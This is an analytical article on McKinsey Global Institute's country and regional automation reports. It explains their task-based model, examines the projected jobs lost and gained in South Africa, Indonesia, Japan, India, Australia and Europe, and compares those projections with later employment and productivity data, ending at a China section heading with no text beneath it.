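# McKinsey's country and regional reports on automation and the future of work, 2018–2021

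## The reports and the model behind them

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the business and economics research arm of McKinsey & Company, a management consultancy. In 2017 it published two global reports on how robots and artificial intelligence could affect employment. *A future that works* (January 2017), by James Manyika, Michael Chui, Mehdi Miremadi and colleagues, estimated the share of existing work that machines could do. *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (December 2017), by Manyika, Susan Lund, Chui and colleagues, added an estimate of the jobs that growth and investment might create by 2030. MGI and McKinsey's national offices then applied the same model to individual countries and regions. Between March 2019 and January 2021 they published results for Australia, Indonesia, South Africa, Europe, Japan and China.

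Most of the headline figures are estimates of how many million jobs will be lost or gained by 2030. They are calculated in largely the same way everywhere, using some data from the country in question and some from the United States.

### The country reports

McKinsey's Australian office published the first report, *Australia's automation opportunity*, in March 2019. The Indonesian office presented *Automation and the future of work in Indonesia* in Jakarta that September, as Kompas reported in *Automation to create new jobs* (2019). *The future of work in South Africa* came out the same month. MGI published *The future of work in Europe* in June 2020. The Japanese office's *The future of work in Japan* is dated July 1, 2020 in *The Tokyo Olympics*, a short McKinsey promotional item. MGI's *Reskilling China* followed in January 2021.

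| Country or region | Published | Publisher | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | March 2019 | McKinsey, Australia | Charlie Taylor, Jules Carrigan, Hassan Noura and colleagues |
| Indonesia | September 2019 | McKinsey, Indonesia | Kaushik Das, Phillia Wibowo, Michael Chui and colleagues |
| South Africa | September 2019 | McKinsey, South Africa | Nomfanelo Magwentshu, Agesan Rajagopaul, Michael Chui and Alok Singh |
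| Europe | June 2020 | MGI | Sven Smit, Tilman Tacke, Susan Lund and colleagues |
| Japan | July 2020 | McKinsey, Japan | Maya Horii and Yasuaki Sakurai |
| China | January 2021 | MGI | Jonathan Woetzel, Jeongmin Seong, Nick Leung and colleagues |

The office reports also draw on MGI's people and methods, so the difference in publisher matters less than it might seem. Unpar Press, an Indonesian university publisher, lists Michael Chui as a co-author of the Indonesian report, and Chui also co-wrote both 2017 global reports. Bizcommunity, a South African business news site, described the South African study as part of a global McKinsey initiative on the future of work. McKinsey's New Zealand report, *A future that works*, takes its title from the global report, its methods and data from MGI, and some of its text from the Australian report.

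MGI published *India's technology opportunity*, by Noshir Kaka, Anu Madgavkar, James Manyika and colleagues, in December 2014, more than two years before the first of the global automation reports. It estimates the economic value that each of twelve technologies, including mobile internet, digital payments and the automation of knowledge work, could add by 2025. It does not break occupations down into tasks, so its results are not comparable with those for Indonesia or South Africa.

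There does not seem to be a separate report on India from 2018. MGI released a podcast that year, *How will automation affect economies around the world?*, in which Madgavkar discussed India and colleagues discussed China and Europe. The host introduced the episode as a discussion of *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, the December 2017 report that contains the task-based figures for India. *Digital India*, which MGI published in March 2019, has separate estimates that run only to 2025.

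### From occupations to automation potential

The model is based on the observation that technology rarely takes over a whole occupation at once. A shop assistant greets customers, answers questions about products, tidies the shelves and takes payment, and a machine may be able to take payment long before it can greet customers. MGI therefore split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 work activities, drawing mainly on O*NET, a US government database that describes what workers in each occupation do.

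MGI then rated each activity against 18 capabilities, which cover sensory perception, reasoning and other cognitive work, language, social and emotional skills, and physical skills. Slides by Kane (2017), in *A future that works*, list three social capabilities (sensing emotions, reasoning about them and producing an appropriate response) and four physical ones (fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation and mobility). For each activity, MGI judged which capabilities a worker needs and at what level, from below the median person to the top quarter of people. It compared those levels with the ones technology had already reached, in a laboratory or in commercial use. MGI counted an activity as automatable if technology reached the required level on every capability the activity needed.

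The *automation potential* is the share of working time that workers spend on such activities, and that technology could therefore take over, whether or not anyone adopts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shop assistants spend 30 percent of their hours taking payments, 20 percent stocking shelves and 50 percent with customers, and that machines can do only the first two. The occupation's automation potential is then 50 percent. To get a national figure, MGI weighted each occupation by the hours people work in it.

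*A future that works* estimated that technology already demonstrated could automate about half of all working time worldwide. Fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of automatable activities. MGI also projected when technology would reach higher levels on each capability, so its estimates of automation potential rise in later years. For Australia, the projected potential for 2030 was 63 percent. That estimate predates generative AI, which prompted McKinsey to revisit the country in *Generative AI and the future of work in Australia*.

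### From potential to adoption

*Automation adoption* is the share of working time that MGI expected to be automated by a given year. A task that a machine can do may still not be automated by 2030, because someone has to turn the capability into a working product, the product has to cost less than the worker, and firms need time to buy and install it. MGI's estimates allowed for these delays, and for regulation and public acceptance.

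After technical feasibility, the calculation has three parts. MGI first estimated how long developers would need to build a solution for each type of activity. It then compared the falling cost of that solution with local wages and assumed adoption would begin when the solution became competitive. Finally, it modelled adoption as an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. MGI fitted the curves to earlier technologies, which had taken roughly 8 to 28 years to go from commercial availability to near-full adoption.

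Wage differences are the main reason countries adopt the same machine at different times. The host of the McKinsey Global Institute podcast called wage levels a very important influence on the timing of adoption and noted that China's were much lower than those of advanced economies. The country reports support this. At the midpoint, McKinsey projects that 25 percent of working time will be automated by 2030 in Australia and about 16 percent in Indonesia.

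Each of these steps is uncertain, so MGI set the assumptions to two extremes. In the fastest scenario, technology improves quickly, solutions arrive early and firms adopt them at the quickest historical pace. The slowest scenario assumes the opposite. The *midpoint scenario* is the average of the two, but not necessarily the most likely outcome, because MGI attached no probabilities to any of the scenarios. The extremes are far apart. *A future that works* projected that half of today's work activities would be automated by about 2055, but that this could happen 20 years earlier or later.

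In the midpoint scenario for Australia, machines take over 25 percent of working time by 2030, although they could technically take over 63 percent. People still do the work that makes up the 38-point difference.

### From hours to jobs

The next step converts hours into *displaced jobs*, on the assumption that each hour automated removes the same share of employment. If machines take over a quarter of the hours, a quarter of the jobs go. With an Australian labour force of about 14 million, the midpoint works out as follows:

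automation adoption × labour force = displaced jobs

0.25 × 14 million = 3.5 million

McKinsey reported this figure, but the formula in the appendix to the Australian report multiplies the labour force by *one minus* the automation potential. That formula gives 10.5 million for the 25 percent and about 5.2 million for the 63 percent. These results are the number of jobs that remain after automation, which contradicts the appendix's own text. The published 3.5 million follows from the text, so the error seems to be in the printed formula and not in the calculation.

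A displaced job in these reports is a full-time equivalent, which measures a quantity of work and not the number of people laid off. If four clerks each lose a quarter of their tasks, the reports count one displaced job. Their employer might dismiss one of them, but could also keep all four and give them other work or shorten their hours.

The conversion fits some labour markets worse than others. Madgavkar pointed out in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast that most Indian workers are in the informal sector, where people take whatever work they can find and unemployment stays near 4 percent whether the economy is strong or weak. Automation there might mainly reduce earnings or hours, much of which would not appear in a count of lost jobs.

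### Where the new jobs come from

*Jobs lost, jobs gained* added the other side of the ledger. MGI picked seven *catalysts of labour demand*, trends from which it derived new jobs:

- rising incomes
- health care for ageing populations
- the development and use of technology
- infrastructure
- buildings
- energy transitions and efficiency
- the shift of unpaid domestic work, such as childcare and cooking, into the paid economy

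For each one, MGI projected spending or demand to 2030 and estimated how many workers it would take to meet it. Rising incomes account for much of the projected demand for workers in developing countries. Jonathan Woetzel, an MGI director in Shanghai, said in the same podcast that China's growing middle class spends more on health care, education, recreation and consumer goods, which creates jobs for the people who provide them.

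MGI modelled the catalysts under two scenarios. In the *trendline scenario*, spending follows existing trends, while in the *step-up scenario* governments and firms deliberately invest more, for instance in infrastructure and housing. The choice of scenario can change a country's net result by many millions of jobs. Bizcommunity reported the same set-up for South Africa, where the researchers compared a range of adoption scenarios with the demand created by the seven catalysts.

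Some of the country reports also include *new occupations*, kinds of jobs that do not yet exist. Nobody can list these in advance, so MGI extrapolated from the rate at which new kinds of work appeared in the past. In the podcast, Jacques Bughin, an MGI director in Brussels, put that rate at about 10 percent of jobs per decade and gave search marketing and cloud engineering as examples. This is the least testable part of the model. A past average does not indicate where the new work will appear or who will be qualified to do it, and there is no particular reason to expect Indonesia to produce new occupations at a rate derived from American history.

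### Local inputs and American tasks

Each country study used local data on wages, the mix of sectors and occupations, and demographics, which determine the size of the future labour force and the demand for health care. These inputs explain most of the differences between the national results. The data on what people do in each occupation came from O*NET, a US database, so in the model, accountants and farm workers in Indonesia or South Africa have the same mix of activities as those in the United States.

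Economists had already begun to question such assumptions. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, treating each occupation as a unit. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and found that people with the same job title often do quite different things. Many workers in occupations classed as high-risk spent a good part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. They estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk, and their estimates across 21 countries ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

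This objection applies only partly to MGI, which had also moved from whole occupations to activities. Arntz and colleagues' figure of 9 percent is also compatible with MGI's estimate that half of all working time could be automated, because they counted jobs in which nearly everything is automatable, whereas MGI counted automatable hours across all jobs. But MGI still gave every worker in an occupation the same profile, and the survey evidence shows how much workers in the same occupation differ. Arntz and colleagues also relied partly on American data, since they estimated the link between tasks and automatability for the United States and then applied it to the other countries.

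A more direct test came later, in *Technology, Skills, and Globalization* (2022), in which Piotr Lewandowski, Albert Park, Wojciech Hardy and colleagues used surveys of workers in 47 countries to measure how routine each job is, in a way consistent with O*NET. They found that work within the same occupation differed substantially between countries and was more routine in poorer ones. The mix of occupations accounted for about one fifth of the variation between countries. Technology, such as the use of computers at work, was by far the most important factor.

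This finding is a problem for the country reports because occupational mix, one of the main things MGI adjusted when it estimated a country's automation potential, on this evidence captures only a small part of how work differs between countries. Routine tasks are generally easier to automate, so American task profiles probably understate what technology could do in Indonesia, South Africa or India. The error should be smaller for Australia, where workplaces use much the same technology as American ones.

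The size of the error is unknown, because routine intensity and MGI's automation potential are different measures and one does not convert neatly into the other. A higher potential would not necessarily mean faster adoption, either. Cheap labour and a lack of equipment keep work routine in poorer countries, but they also give firms there reasons to put off buying machines. Readers can reasonably trust the ranking of sectors within a country more than small differences between a rich country and a poor one.

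### What the scenarios leave out

McKinsey described the results as scenarios, not forecasts, and acknowledged several simplifications. One is that the job counts omit the feedback between wages and automation. If automation displaced millions of people, many would compete for the remaining jobs and wages might fall, which would make further automation less attractive. A labour shortage would have the opposite effect. The Australian team did, however, examine unemployment and inequality in a separate exercise.

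MGI also simplified its automation estimates by applying adoption rates to the jobs people held when the data were collected, even though the mix of occupations will have shifted by 2030. This does little harm in a slowly changing economy, but it matters more in China and India. Woetzel told the McKinsey Global Institute podcast that roughly 300 million people in China had yet to move from farms to cities, and that 10 to 12 million changed their work every year. Madgavkar said that about 45 percent of India's labour force still depended on agriculture. Many of the jobs that MGI counts as automated in such countries would have disappeared anyway, as workers left for construction, transport or trade.

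McKinsey's way of presenting ranges may mislead readers more than either of these. The Australian report projected that 25 to 46 percent of working time would be automated by 2030, or 3.5 million to 6.5 million jobs. This range runs from the midpoint to the fastest scenario and omits the slower half of the possibilities, so readers could mistake the midpoint for the low end. Because the midpoint is the average of the slowest and fastest scenarios, the slowest would be about 4 percent, or fewer than 600,000 jobs.

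The slow case does appear in the Indonesian summary, where McKinsey wrote that the 16 percent could be higher with faster adoption or drop almost to zero with slow adoption. By the same arithmetic, the fastest scenario would be around 32 percent. McKinsey also wrote that automation could displace "as many as" 23 million jobs, which sounds like a maximum but corresponds to the midpoint. Kompas reported the number as a projection that automation would replace 23 million jobs by 2030.

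Leaving the slow scenario out of the Australian headline, with its lower bound of 3.5 million, implies that large-scale displacement is certain and only its extent is in doubt, which the model does not support. There is a case for the omission, since a range that starts near zero is not much help to a government that is planning for retraining and wants to know how bad things could get. McKinsey also argued that slow adoption would hold back productivity and growth. Since rising incomes are a major source of the new jobs, it would be inconsistent to combine almost no displacement with the full number of jobs created.

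## Jobs lost and jobs gained in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Japan

Each country report compares the jobs that automation displaces with the jobs that growth, investment and new kinds of work might create. A positive difference is a "net gain". The South African and Indonesian reports measure this gain from a *2030 baseline*, the employment or labour force that McKinsey projected for 2030 before counting automation and the seven catalysts. That baseline is already well above the number of people who had jobs at the time of the research, so the net gain is not the total increase in jobs between then and 2030.

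The table below reconstructs the balance of jobs lost and gained in the two countries, in millions of jobs, from components spread over several exhibits in the reports. McKinsey does not present them in this form.

| | South Africa | Indonesia, low | Indonesia, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced by automation | −3.3 | −23 | −23 |
| Created by productivity growth (South Africa) or trendline spending (Indonesia) | +1.8 | +27 | +27 |
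| Created by step-up investment | +1.5 | not counted | +9 |
| New occupations | +1.2 | not counted | +10 |
| Net gain | +1.2 | +4 | +23 |

All three columns use the midpoint scenario for automation, so the Indonesian range reflects uncertainty about how many jobs the economy will create but not about how many it will lose.

### South Africa

The South African report estimated that automation could displace 3.3 million jobs by 2030, about 17 percent of a baseline of 19.5 million. Higher productivity would create 1.8 million jobs by raising incomes and spending, and deliberate investment under the step-up scenario would create another 1.5 million. These gains would only offset the jobs displaced, so the headline net gain of 1.2 million consists entirely of jobs in occupations that do not yet exist.

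Of the three components, the new occupations have the weakest support. Without them, South Africa breaks even on jobs. If the government and firms also fail to make the step-up investment, the country has a net loss of 1.5 million jobs. One could add the components in a different order and conclude that the gain depends on the investment rather than the new occupations.

McKinsey's *How to harness technology for growth in South Africa* attributes the gain to the same three sources: productivity, infrastructure and roles "that we don't even know of yet". It adds that the gains are "by no means guaranteed", but doesn't mention in that passage that the unknown roles are as large as the whole gain. The growth assumptions are ambitious too. McKinsey expected technology to triple the country's productivity growth and add more than a percentage point to annual economic growth over a decade. From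 2017 to 2024, the economy grew by less than 1 percent a year on average.

South Africa had 16.1 million people in work in 2016, so the 2030 baseline of 19.5 million already assumes 3.4 million additional jobs, nearly three times the net gain of 1.2 million. With the full net gain, employment in 2030 would be 20.7 million. In the pessimistic case, it would be 18 million, which is 1.5 million below the baseline but still 1.9 million more than in 2016.

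Employment has grown more slowly than the baseline projected. Statistics South Africa counted 17.1 million employed people in the third quarter of 2025. Straight-line growth from 16.1 million to 19.5 million would have brought the number to about 18.3 million by then. To reach the baseline by late 2030, the country would need to add about 480,000 jobs a year, more than four times its average since 2016. Even reaching the pessimistic case's 18 million would require 180,000 a year, still faster than the recent pace.

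These figures do not show that the automation estimate was wrong, because a shortfall in 2025 is compatible with a great deal of automation or with hardly any. The baseline describes employment without automation or the catalysts, which nobody can observe. Statisticians count the jobs that exist after any automation, any new occupations and events that the model did not consider, such as the pandemic, which reduced employment by 2.2 million in the second quarter of 2020. MGI's adoption curves also start slowly, so much of the projected displacement would come late in the decade.

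The comparison shows that the net gain of 1.2 million jobs is a poor guide to how many South Africans will have work. About 8 million people were unemployed in the third quarter of 2025, or 31.9 percent of the labour force. If the baseline is 2 million too high, the country could gain all 1.2 million jobs and still have fewer jobs in 2030 than the baseline figure.

### Indonesia

Indonesia's balance is stronger because job gains exceed losses even in the low estimate. McKinsey projected 27 million to 46 million new jobs against 23 million displaced, and expected much of the demand to come from rising incomes and spending on infrastructure and buildings. The low figure follows existing trends, while the high one adds about 9 million step-up jobs and 10 million in new occupations.

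The summary's figures for net job gains are confusing. McKinsey gave a net gain of 4 million to 23 million jobs, "including" 10 million people in occupations that do not exist yet. The 10 million can only be part of the upper figure. If the gain of 4 million included them, all other work would have to shrink by 6 million, but the trendline jobs alone outnumber the displaced ones. The figure 23 million also appears twice, once as the number of jobs displaced and once as the largest net gain.

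New occupations equal about 6 percent of the South African baseline and 7 percent of the Indonesian one. McKinsey seems to have applied much the same historical rate to two very different economies, which would explain why new occupations determine the South African result but only enlarge the Indonesian one.

If the 23 million jobs displaced in Indonesia correspond to 16 percent of working time, McKinsey's baseline is about 144 million jobs. Statistics Indonesia counted 118 million people in work in August 2016. The difference is close to the 25 million people McKinsey expected to enter the labour force by 2030. The baseline therefore appears to assume that all of them find work, before the model adds or subtracts any jobs.

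Indonesia would need roughly 25 million jobs for entrants to the workforce and another 23 million to replace those lost to automation. Jobs for the entrants are assumed in the model, so the trendline estimate of 27 million jobs gained is set against only the 23 million lost. The smaller net gain of 4 million is therefore in addition to the entrants' jobs, and it doesn't imply that most entrants will be unemployed.

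The low estimate of job creation, 27 million, is just under 19 percent of the baseline of 144 million jobs, so the net gain would vanish if machines took over 19 percent of working time instead of 16. In the fastest scenario, at around 32 percent, displacement would reach about 46 million and offset even the highest estimate of job creation. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it holds job creation constant, while faster automation would probably raise productivity and incomes. Still, the projected net gain depends heavily on the choice of the midpoint scenario.

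Total employment in Indonesia has grown faster than the baseline. Statistics Indonesia counted 146.5 million people in work in August 2025, more than the figure implied for 2030, though changes in the survey's population weights may account for part of the increase. As in South Africa, total employment does not show how many jobs automation removed and how many growth added, so it cannot be used to test the 23 million estimate.

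It also doesn't show what kind of work people found. Close to 60 percent of Indonesian workers were in informal employment in 2025, for instance as self-employed traders or unpaid helpers in a family business. As in India, full-time equivalents are a poor measure of such work. McKinsey cited the ride-hailing companies Go-Jek and Grab as examples of job creation for the unemployed and underemployed. A driver who moves from casual work to one of these apps may earn more, but total employment stays the same.

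The summary also includes McKinsey's estimate that online commerce could directly or indirectly support up to 26 million full-time-equivalent jobs by 2022. This figure cannot be added to the other estimates, such as the 27 million new jobs expected from trendline spending by 2030, because the jobs it counts are not necessarily new. A shop that moves its sales online may keep the same staff, who then count as supported by online commerce.

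Even when a country gains more jobs than it loses, many people have to change their work. McKinsey estimated that 6 million to 29 million people in Indonesia, or 4 to 20 percent of the baseline, might have to move to a different category of occupation by 2030. The upper figure exceeds the 23 million jobs displaced at the midpoint, presumably because it reflects faster adoption. McKinsey expected demand to grow in construction, manufacturing, trade, hospitality, education and health care. People with secondary education would gain the most jobs, while those with college or advanced degrees would see the largest percentage increase. A farm worker who never finished school could therefore lose a job and not qualify for most of the new ones, even in a country with a large net gain.

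### Japan

For Japan, McKinsey projected a net loss of jobs and a shortage of workers at the same time. Automation would displace 16.6 million jobs by 2030 and growth would create 12.4 million, which leaves 4.2 million fewer. But the labour force would shrink from 66.5 million to 60.8 million, a fall of 5.7 million. Since the number of workers falls by more than the number of jobs, 1.5 million positions remain unfilled:

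66.5 million − 16.6 million + 12.4 million = 62.3 million jobs

62.3 million − 60.8 million = a shortage of 1.5 million workers

This reconstruction assumes that everyone in the initial labour force had a job, although roughly 3 percent of Japanese workers were unemployed at the time. It also uses a different baseline from the South African balance. The South African net gain comes on top of the employment projected for 2030, whereas the Japanese calculation starts from the present labour force and compares the result with the future one. The Japanese loss of 4.2 million jobs and the South African gain of 1.2 million are therefore not directly comparable, and a table ranking countries by net jobs would be misleading.

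MGI's 2017 report *Jobs lost, jobs gained* had reached a similar conclusion. It projected that Japan's workforce would shrink by about 4 million by 2030, and that jobs and workers could be roughly in balance if the country invested more and new occupations appeared. The later report assumed a steeper fall in the labour force. If it had assumed a fall of 4 million, its figure of 4.2 million net job losses would have implied a small surplus of workers.

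Japan's labour-force projection is easier to check than the South African baseline because statisticians count the labour force every month. The starting figure of 66.5 million matches the official count for 2016. If the projected decline had been steady, about 63.2 million people would have been working or looking for work in 2024. Japan's Labour Force Survey recorded an average of 69.6 million that year, about 3 million more than in 2016. More women and older people took jobs, which more than made up for the decline in the working-age population.

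Japan's labour force now looks very unlikely to fall to 60.8 million by 2030, because it would have to lose nearly 9 million people in six years. On McKinsey's estimate of jobs, Japan would be short of workers only if the labour force fell below 62.3 million. At its 2024 size, the labour force would give Japan a surplus of 7.3 million workers.

Yet Japanese employers are short of staff. The OECD reported 1.6 vacancies for every applicant at the public employment service in 2019, the highest ratio since the 1970s. Vacancies still outnumbered applicants in 2020 and 2021, despite the pandemic. In the Bank of Japan's business survey, firms reported labour shortages at levels last seen in the early 1990s. The OECD found such reports at all skill levels and across industries and firm sizes.

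McKinsey was right that labour would be scarce in Japan, but so far not for the reason it gave. The supply of labour was larger than expected, and demand was larger still. McKinsey's model projected that automation would displace 16.6 million jobs between 2016 and 2030 and that the economy would create 12.4 million, a net loss of 4.2 million. Instead, employment rose from under 65 million in 2016 to 67.8 million in 2024. Compared with a steady path to the 2030 figures, automation has displaced fewer jobs, the economy has created more, or both. Total employment is not enough to tell which, and displacement could still accelerate before 2030.

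The sum above also leaves out the effect of supply and demand on each other. Employers who cannot find staff may raise wages, offer shorter hours or keep people on past retirement age. Some people who had not been looking for work then take jobs, which reduces the shortage. A shortage can also make firms automate sooner, so the three numbers in McKinsey's balance partly depend on one another.

In a later projection, the Recruit Works Institute, a research organisation belonging to the Japanese staffing company Recruit, expected the number of workers to follow a different path, levelling off for a few years and then falling steeply. This would leave Japan short of 3.41 million workers by 2030 and 11 million by 2040. The 2040 shortage is about equal to the number of people employed in the Kinki region around Osaka. The simulation assumes little economic growth, and stronger growth would increase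 the shortage.

For 2030, the Recruit Works Institute projects a labour shortage more than twice McKinsey's, even though it expects labour supply to hold up for longer. Its estimate therefore implies much higher demand for labour than the 62.3 million jobs in McKinsey's balance. Recent employment figures fit the institute's projection better. The institute also predicts a steep fall in supply, but this has not yet been confirmed, and similar predictions, including McKinsey's, put the fall too early.

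### India

In *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, MGI's midpoint estimate was that automation would replace 9 percent of working time in India by 2030, equivalent to about 57 million jobs. Low wages hold the percentage down, but the number of jobs is still high because the workforce is so large. These figures imply a workforce of about 630 million, far more than India had in 2017, so MGI must have applied the percentage to something close to the future labour force.

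MGI expected India's labour force to grow by 138 million people, or about 30 percent, between 2017 and 2030. India would need roughly 195 million new jobs to employ these new entrants and replace the work that machines take over. Less than a third of those jobs would be needed because of automation. MGI concluded that India could create enough jobs for both new entrants and displaced workers, but only with the higher investment of the step-up scenario.

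*Digital India* projected that by 2025 digital technology could create 60 million to 65 million jobs through higher productivity, while 40 million to 45 million workers could see their jobs "displaced or transformed". The difference between these ranges, 15 million to 25 million, is not a net gain in the sense of the other reports, because someone whose job is transformed may still have it. For example, a shopkeeper who starts to order stock and accept payments by phone could be among the 40 million to 45 million without losing any work.

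The 57 million jobs in the 2017 report, by contrast, are full-time equivalents. *Digital India* also looked at how digital services could affect sectors such as farming, retail and logistics, whereas the 2017 estimate covers only the automation of tasks. For example, a mobile app that helps a farmer find a buyer automates almost nothing, but it may raise income and create work in transport.

The two reports' estimates for India differ in their target year, in the technologies they cover and in what they count as an affected job, and neither report gives a way to convert one into the other. The 40 million to 45 million jobs affected by 2025 therefore cannot be treated as part of the 57 million affected by 2030, and the 60 million to 65 million new jobs in *Digital India* cannot be used to offset the 57 million in the other report.

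*Digital India* contains the only one of these projections whose target year has passed, but official statistics are little help in judging it. In the Periodic Labour Force Survey, the share of women aged 15 and over who worked or looked for work rose from 23 percent in 2017–18 to 42 percent in 2023–24. That increase represents tens of millions of women, many of whom went into farming or self-employment. Agriculture's share of all workers rose from 44 to 46 percent over the same period, although it usually falls as an economy develops.

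Changes of this size would hide a digital gain of 15 million to 25 million jobs even if it had occurred in full. The survey records a worker's industry, occupation and type of employment, but not whether digital technology created or transformed the job.

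## Changing occupations in Australia, Europe and China

The number of displaced jobs can differ from the number of people who have to change occupations. Suppose a bank employs ten clerks and software takes over 30 percent of their hours. McKinsey would count this as three displaced jobs. If two clerks retire and one retrains as a nurse, only one person has made an *occupational transition*, a move to a different category of occupation. The other seven are still clerks, but they probably have to learn the new software.

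The reports on Australia, Europe and China all estimate occupational transitions. The Australian report adds unemployment and inequality to the common model, MGI's European report adds an analysis of local labour markets, and its Chinese report adds a count of hours of work by the skills they require.

| | Work displaced by 2030 | Workers changing occupation by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.5–6.5 million jobs | 1.8–5 million |
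| Europe | 53 million jobs (midpoint) | 21 million |
| China | 516 billion hours a year, or about 248 million jobs (midpoint) | 45 million (midpoint) to 220 million (fastest) |

### Australia

McKinsey estimates that 1.8 million to 5 million Australians would change occupation, which is 13 to 36 percent of the labour force. The number of displaced jobs is higher because some people whose work disappears can retire or do the same kind of work for another employer.

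McKinsey also estimated displacement for each local government area, with results from about 21 to 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for the whole country at the midpoint. The model assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, so the differences mostly reflect which occupations are common in each place. They are a poor guide to how hard it would be to find other work. Even if the displacement rate is the same in both places, a driver who loses a job in Sydney can apply to hundreds of employers, while one in a remote mining town may have to move.

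McKinsey built a scenario of how high unemployment might rise during the transition, with a base rate of 5.1 percent and a peak in 2025. If 75 percent of unemployed people find work within a year, the rate reaches 5.4 percent. If only 60 percent do, it reaches 7.3 percent. In a labour force of 14 million, these increases amount to about 40,000 and 300,000 more unemployed people, respectively.

The result is this sensitive because unemployed people accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400,000 people lose their jobs in a year. A year later, 100,000 of them are still looking for work at the higher rate of re-employment, and 160,000 at the lower rate. People who lose their jobs the next year add to that number. McKinsey had to assume the rate of re-employment, so the scenario shows why quick re-employment matters but doesn't predict how quickly people will find work.

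The possible gains are much larger than the cost of a temporary rise in unemployment. McKinsey's *Australia's automation opportunity* estimated that automation could add $1.1 trillion to $4 trillion to the economy over 15 years, or $4,000 to $15,000 a year in extra income per person by 2030. The income figure is an average, although the public summary describes it as a gain for "every Australian". The summary also warns that inequality could widen.

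The warning about inequality comes from a general-equilibrium model, in which wages and prices adjust until supply matches demand across the whole economy. Unlike the job counts, such a model can include automation's effect on wages. McKinsey divided workers into five groups and calculated a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). Without retraining, the coefficient rises by 27 percent, from about 0.32 to 0.41.

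This is a "synthetic" Gini, calculated from the average incomes of the five groups, so it does not measure inequality within them. For example, four people might earn $30,000, $70,000, $80,000 and $120,000, with the two lower earners in one group and the two higher earners in another. The Gini of their individual incomes is 0.23, but the Gini of the group averages, $50,000 and $100,000, is only 0.17. If automation then cut the first person's income to $10,000 and raised the second's to $90,000, the individual Gini would rise to 0.28, but the synthetic Gini would stay at 0.17 because the group's average would not change.

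Retraining could easily have this effect, if some members of a vulnerable group learn new skills and others do not. The true change in inequality could therefore be larger than 27 percent, or smaller if incomes within the groups converge. The starting value of 0.32 happens to be close to Australia's official Gini for household disposable income, but statisticians calculate the official figure from a survey of individual households, so the 0.41 is not a prediction of it.

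McKinsey's public summary also slightly overstates both results. It gives an unemployment spike of "up to 2.5%" and a rise in inequality of up to 30 percent, while the report gives 2.2 percentage points and 27 percent.

The projected unemployment peak did not occur in 2025. The Australian Bureau of Statistics recorded rates between about 4 and 4.5 percent throughout the year, below McKinsey's base rate of 5.1 percent. The pandemic had pushed unemployment above the worst case in July 2020, to about 7.5 percent, but the rate soon fell.

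Low unemployment could mean that displaced workers found new jobs quickly, or that automation displaced few of them. Productivity figures suggest the second. If machines took over 25 percent of working time, and the people they replaced became as productive elsewhere as everyone else, output per hour would rise by a third, or about 2.4 percent a year over twelve years. But McKinsey found in December 2024 that Australia's labour productivity had not grown since 2016, according to the news report *McKinsey critical of Australia's lack of labour productivity growth* (2024), which also mentions stagnating business investment.

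Productivity is an imperfect test, because it depends on much besides automation, and MGI's adoption curves start slowly. Its growth also weakened long before the scenario began. The Australian Government's white paper on employment (2023) noted that productivity growth had slowed since the mid-2000s and was slower in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade in 60 years. But weak investment is more direct evidence of slow automation, since firms have to buy machines and software before they can automate. Neither productivity growth nor investment has visibly recovered since. *2026 State of the Nation* (2026), from the Australian economic think tank CEDA, describes growth in both as "subdued for too long". So far, Australia looks closer to McKinsey's slow scenario, which the headline range left out, than to its midpoint.

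### Europe

The European report covers the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. MGI divided this area into 1,095 local labour markets and grouped those with similar economies and populations into clusters, from fast-growing cities to regions in long-term decline. A national total can hide a serious mismatch between places. If a country loses 100,000 jobs in its small towns and gains 100,000 in its capital, the net change is zero, but many people have to move, commute or go without work.

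MGI expected this kind of mismatch to grow. It projected that 48 cities, with about a fifth of the population, could account for more than half of Europe's job growth to 2030. Euronews (2024) reported from the study that up to 40 percent of European workers could live in regions where the labour market is shrinking. These projections depend partly on jobs continuing to concentrate in the places where they grew before the pandemic. Remote work could weaken that pattern for office jobs, but not for jobs that must be done on site, such as warehouse work and cooking.

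At the midpoint, automation would take over work equivalent to 53 million European jobs. MGI estimated that 21 million people, most of them without tertiary education, would have to change occupations. Another 94 million could stay in theirs but would need retraining, because technology would take over about 20 percent of what they do.

These figures are roughly consistent. If 94 million people keep their occupation but each lose a fifth of their current tasks, that equals about 19 million full-time jobs, or more than a third of the displaced work. The rest would come from people who change occupation, retire or find a similar job elsewhere. Under this projection, most of the Europeans affected would see their jobs change rather than disappear, although an employer could still respond to a 20 percent reduction in tasks by cutting staff.

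MGI also expected the working-age population to fall by 13.5 million by 2030. As in Japan, having fewer workers would make job losses easier to absorb, but only if the remaining workers could do the jobs that employers needed to fill. A redundant cashier, for example, could not replace a retiring nurse without years of training.

The report appeared during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so MGI compared the jobs that automation might displace with those that the pandemic had put at risk. The overlap was largest in accommodation and food services, where 94 percent of the jobs exposed to automation were also exposed to the pandemic, followed by the arts at 80 percent and wholesale and retail at 68 percent. Euronews presented these figures as the percentage of all jobs in each sector that automation could displace, which is hard to reconcile with an average displacement of a little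 over a fifth across the economy.

MGI's definition of jobs at risk from the pandemic included those facing temporary leave or cuts in hours or pay, as well as those that might be lost. The overlap with jobs at risk from automation shows which workers might face two separate threats, but it doesn't show that firms would replace them with machines when restaurants and shops reopened.

European employment recovered strongly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 75.8 percent of people aged 20 to 64 had a job in 2024. That was up from about 73 percent in 2019 and the highest rate since the series began in 2009. Unemployment was around 6 percent. Higher participation has so far offset much of the pressure from ageing, as it did in Japan.

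The recovery is good evidence that the pandemic did not cause lasting mass unemployment in the EU, but weaker evidence about automation. The EU figures exclude the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and an employment rate does not measure how many people changed occupation or learned new skills. A high rate for the whole EU is also compatible with the regional decline that MGI projected.

### China

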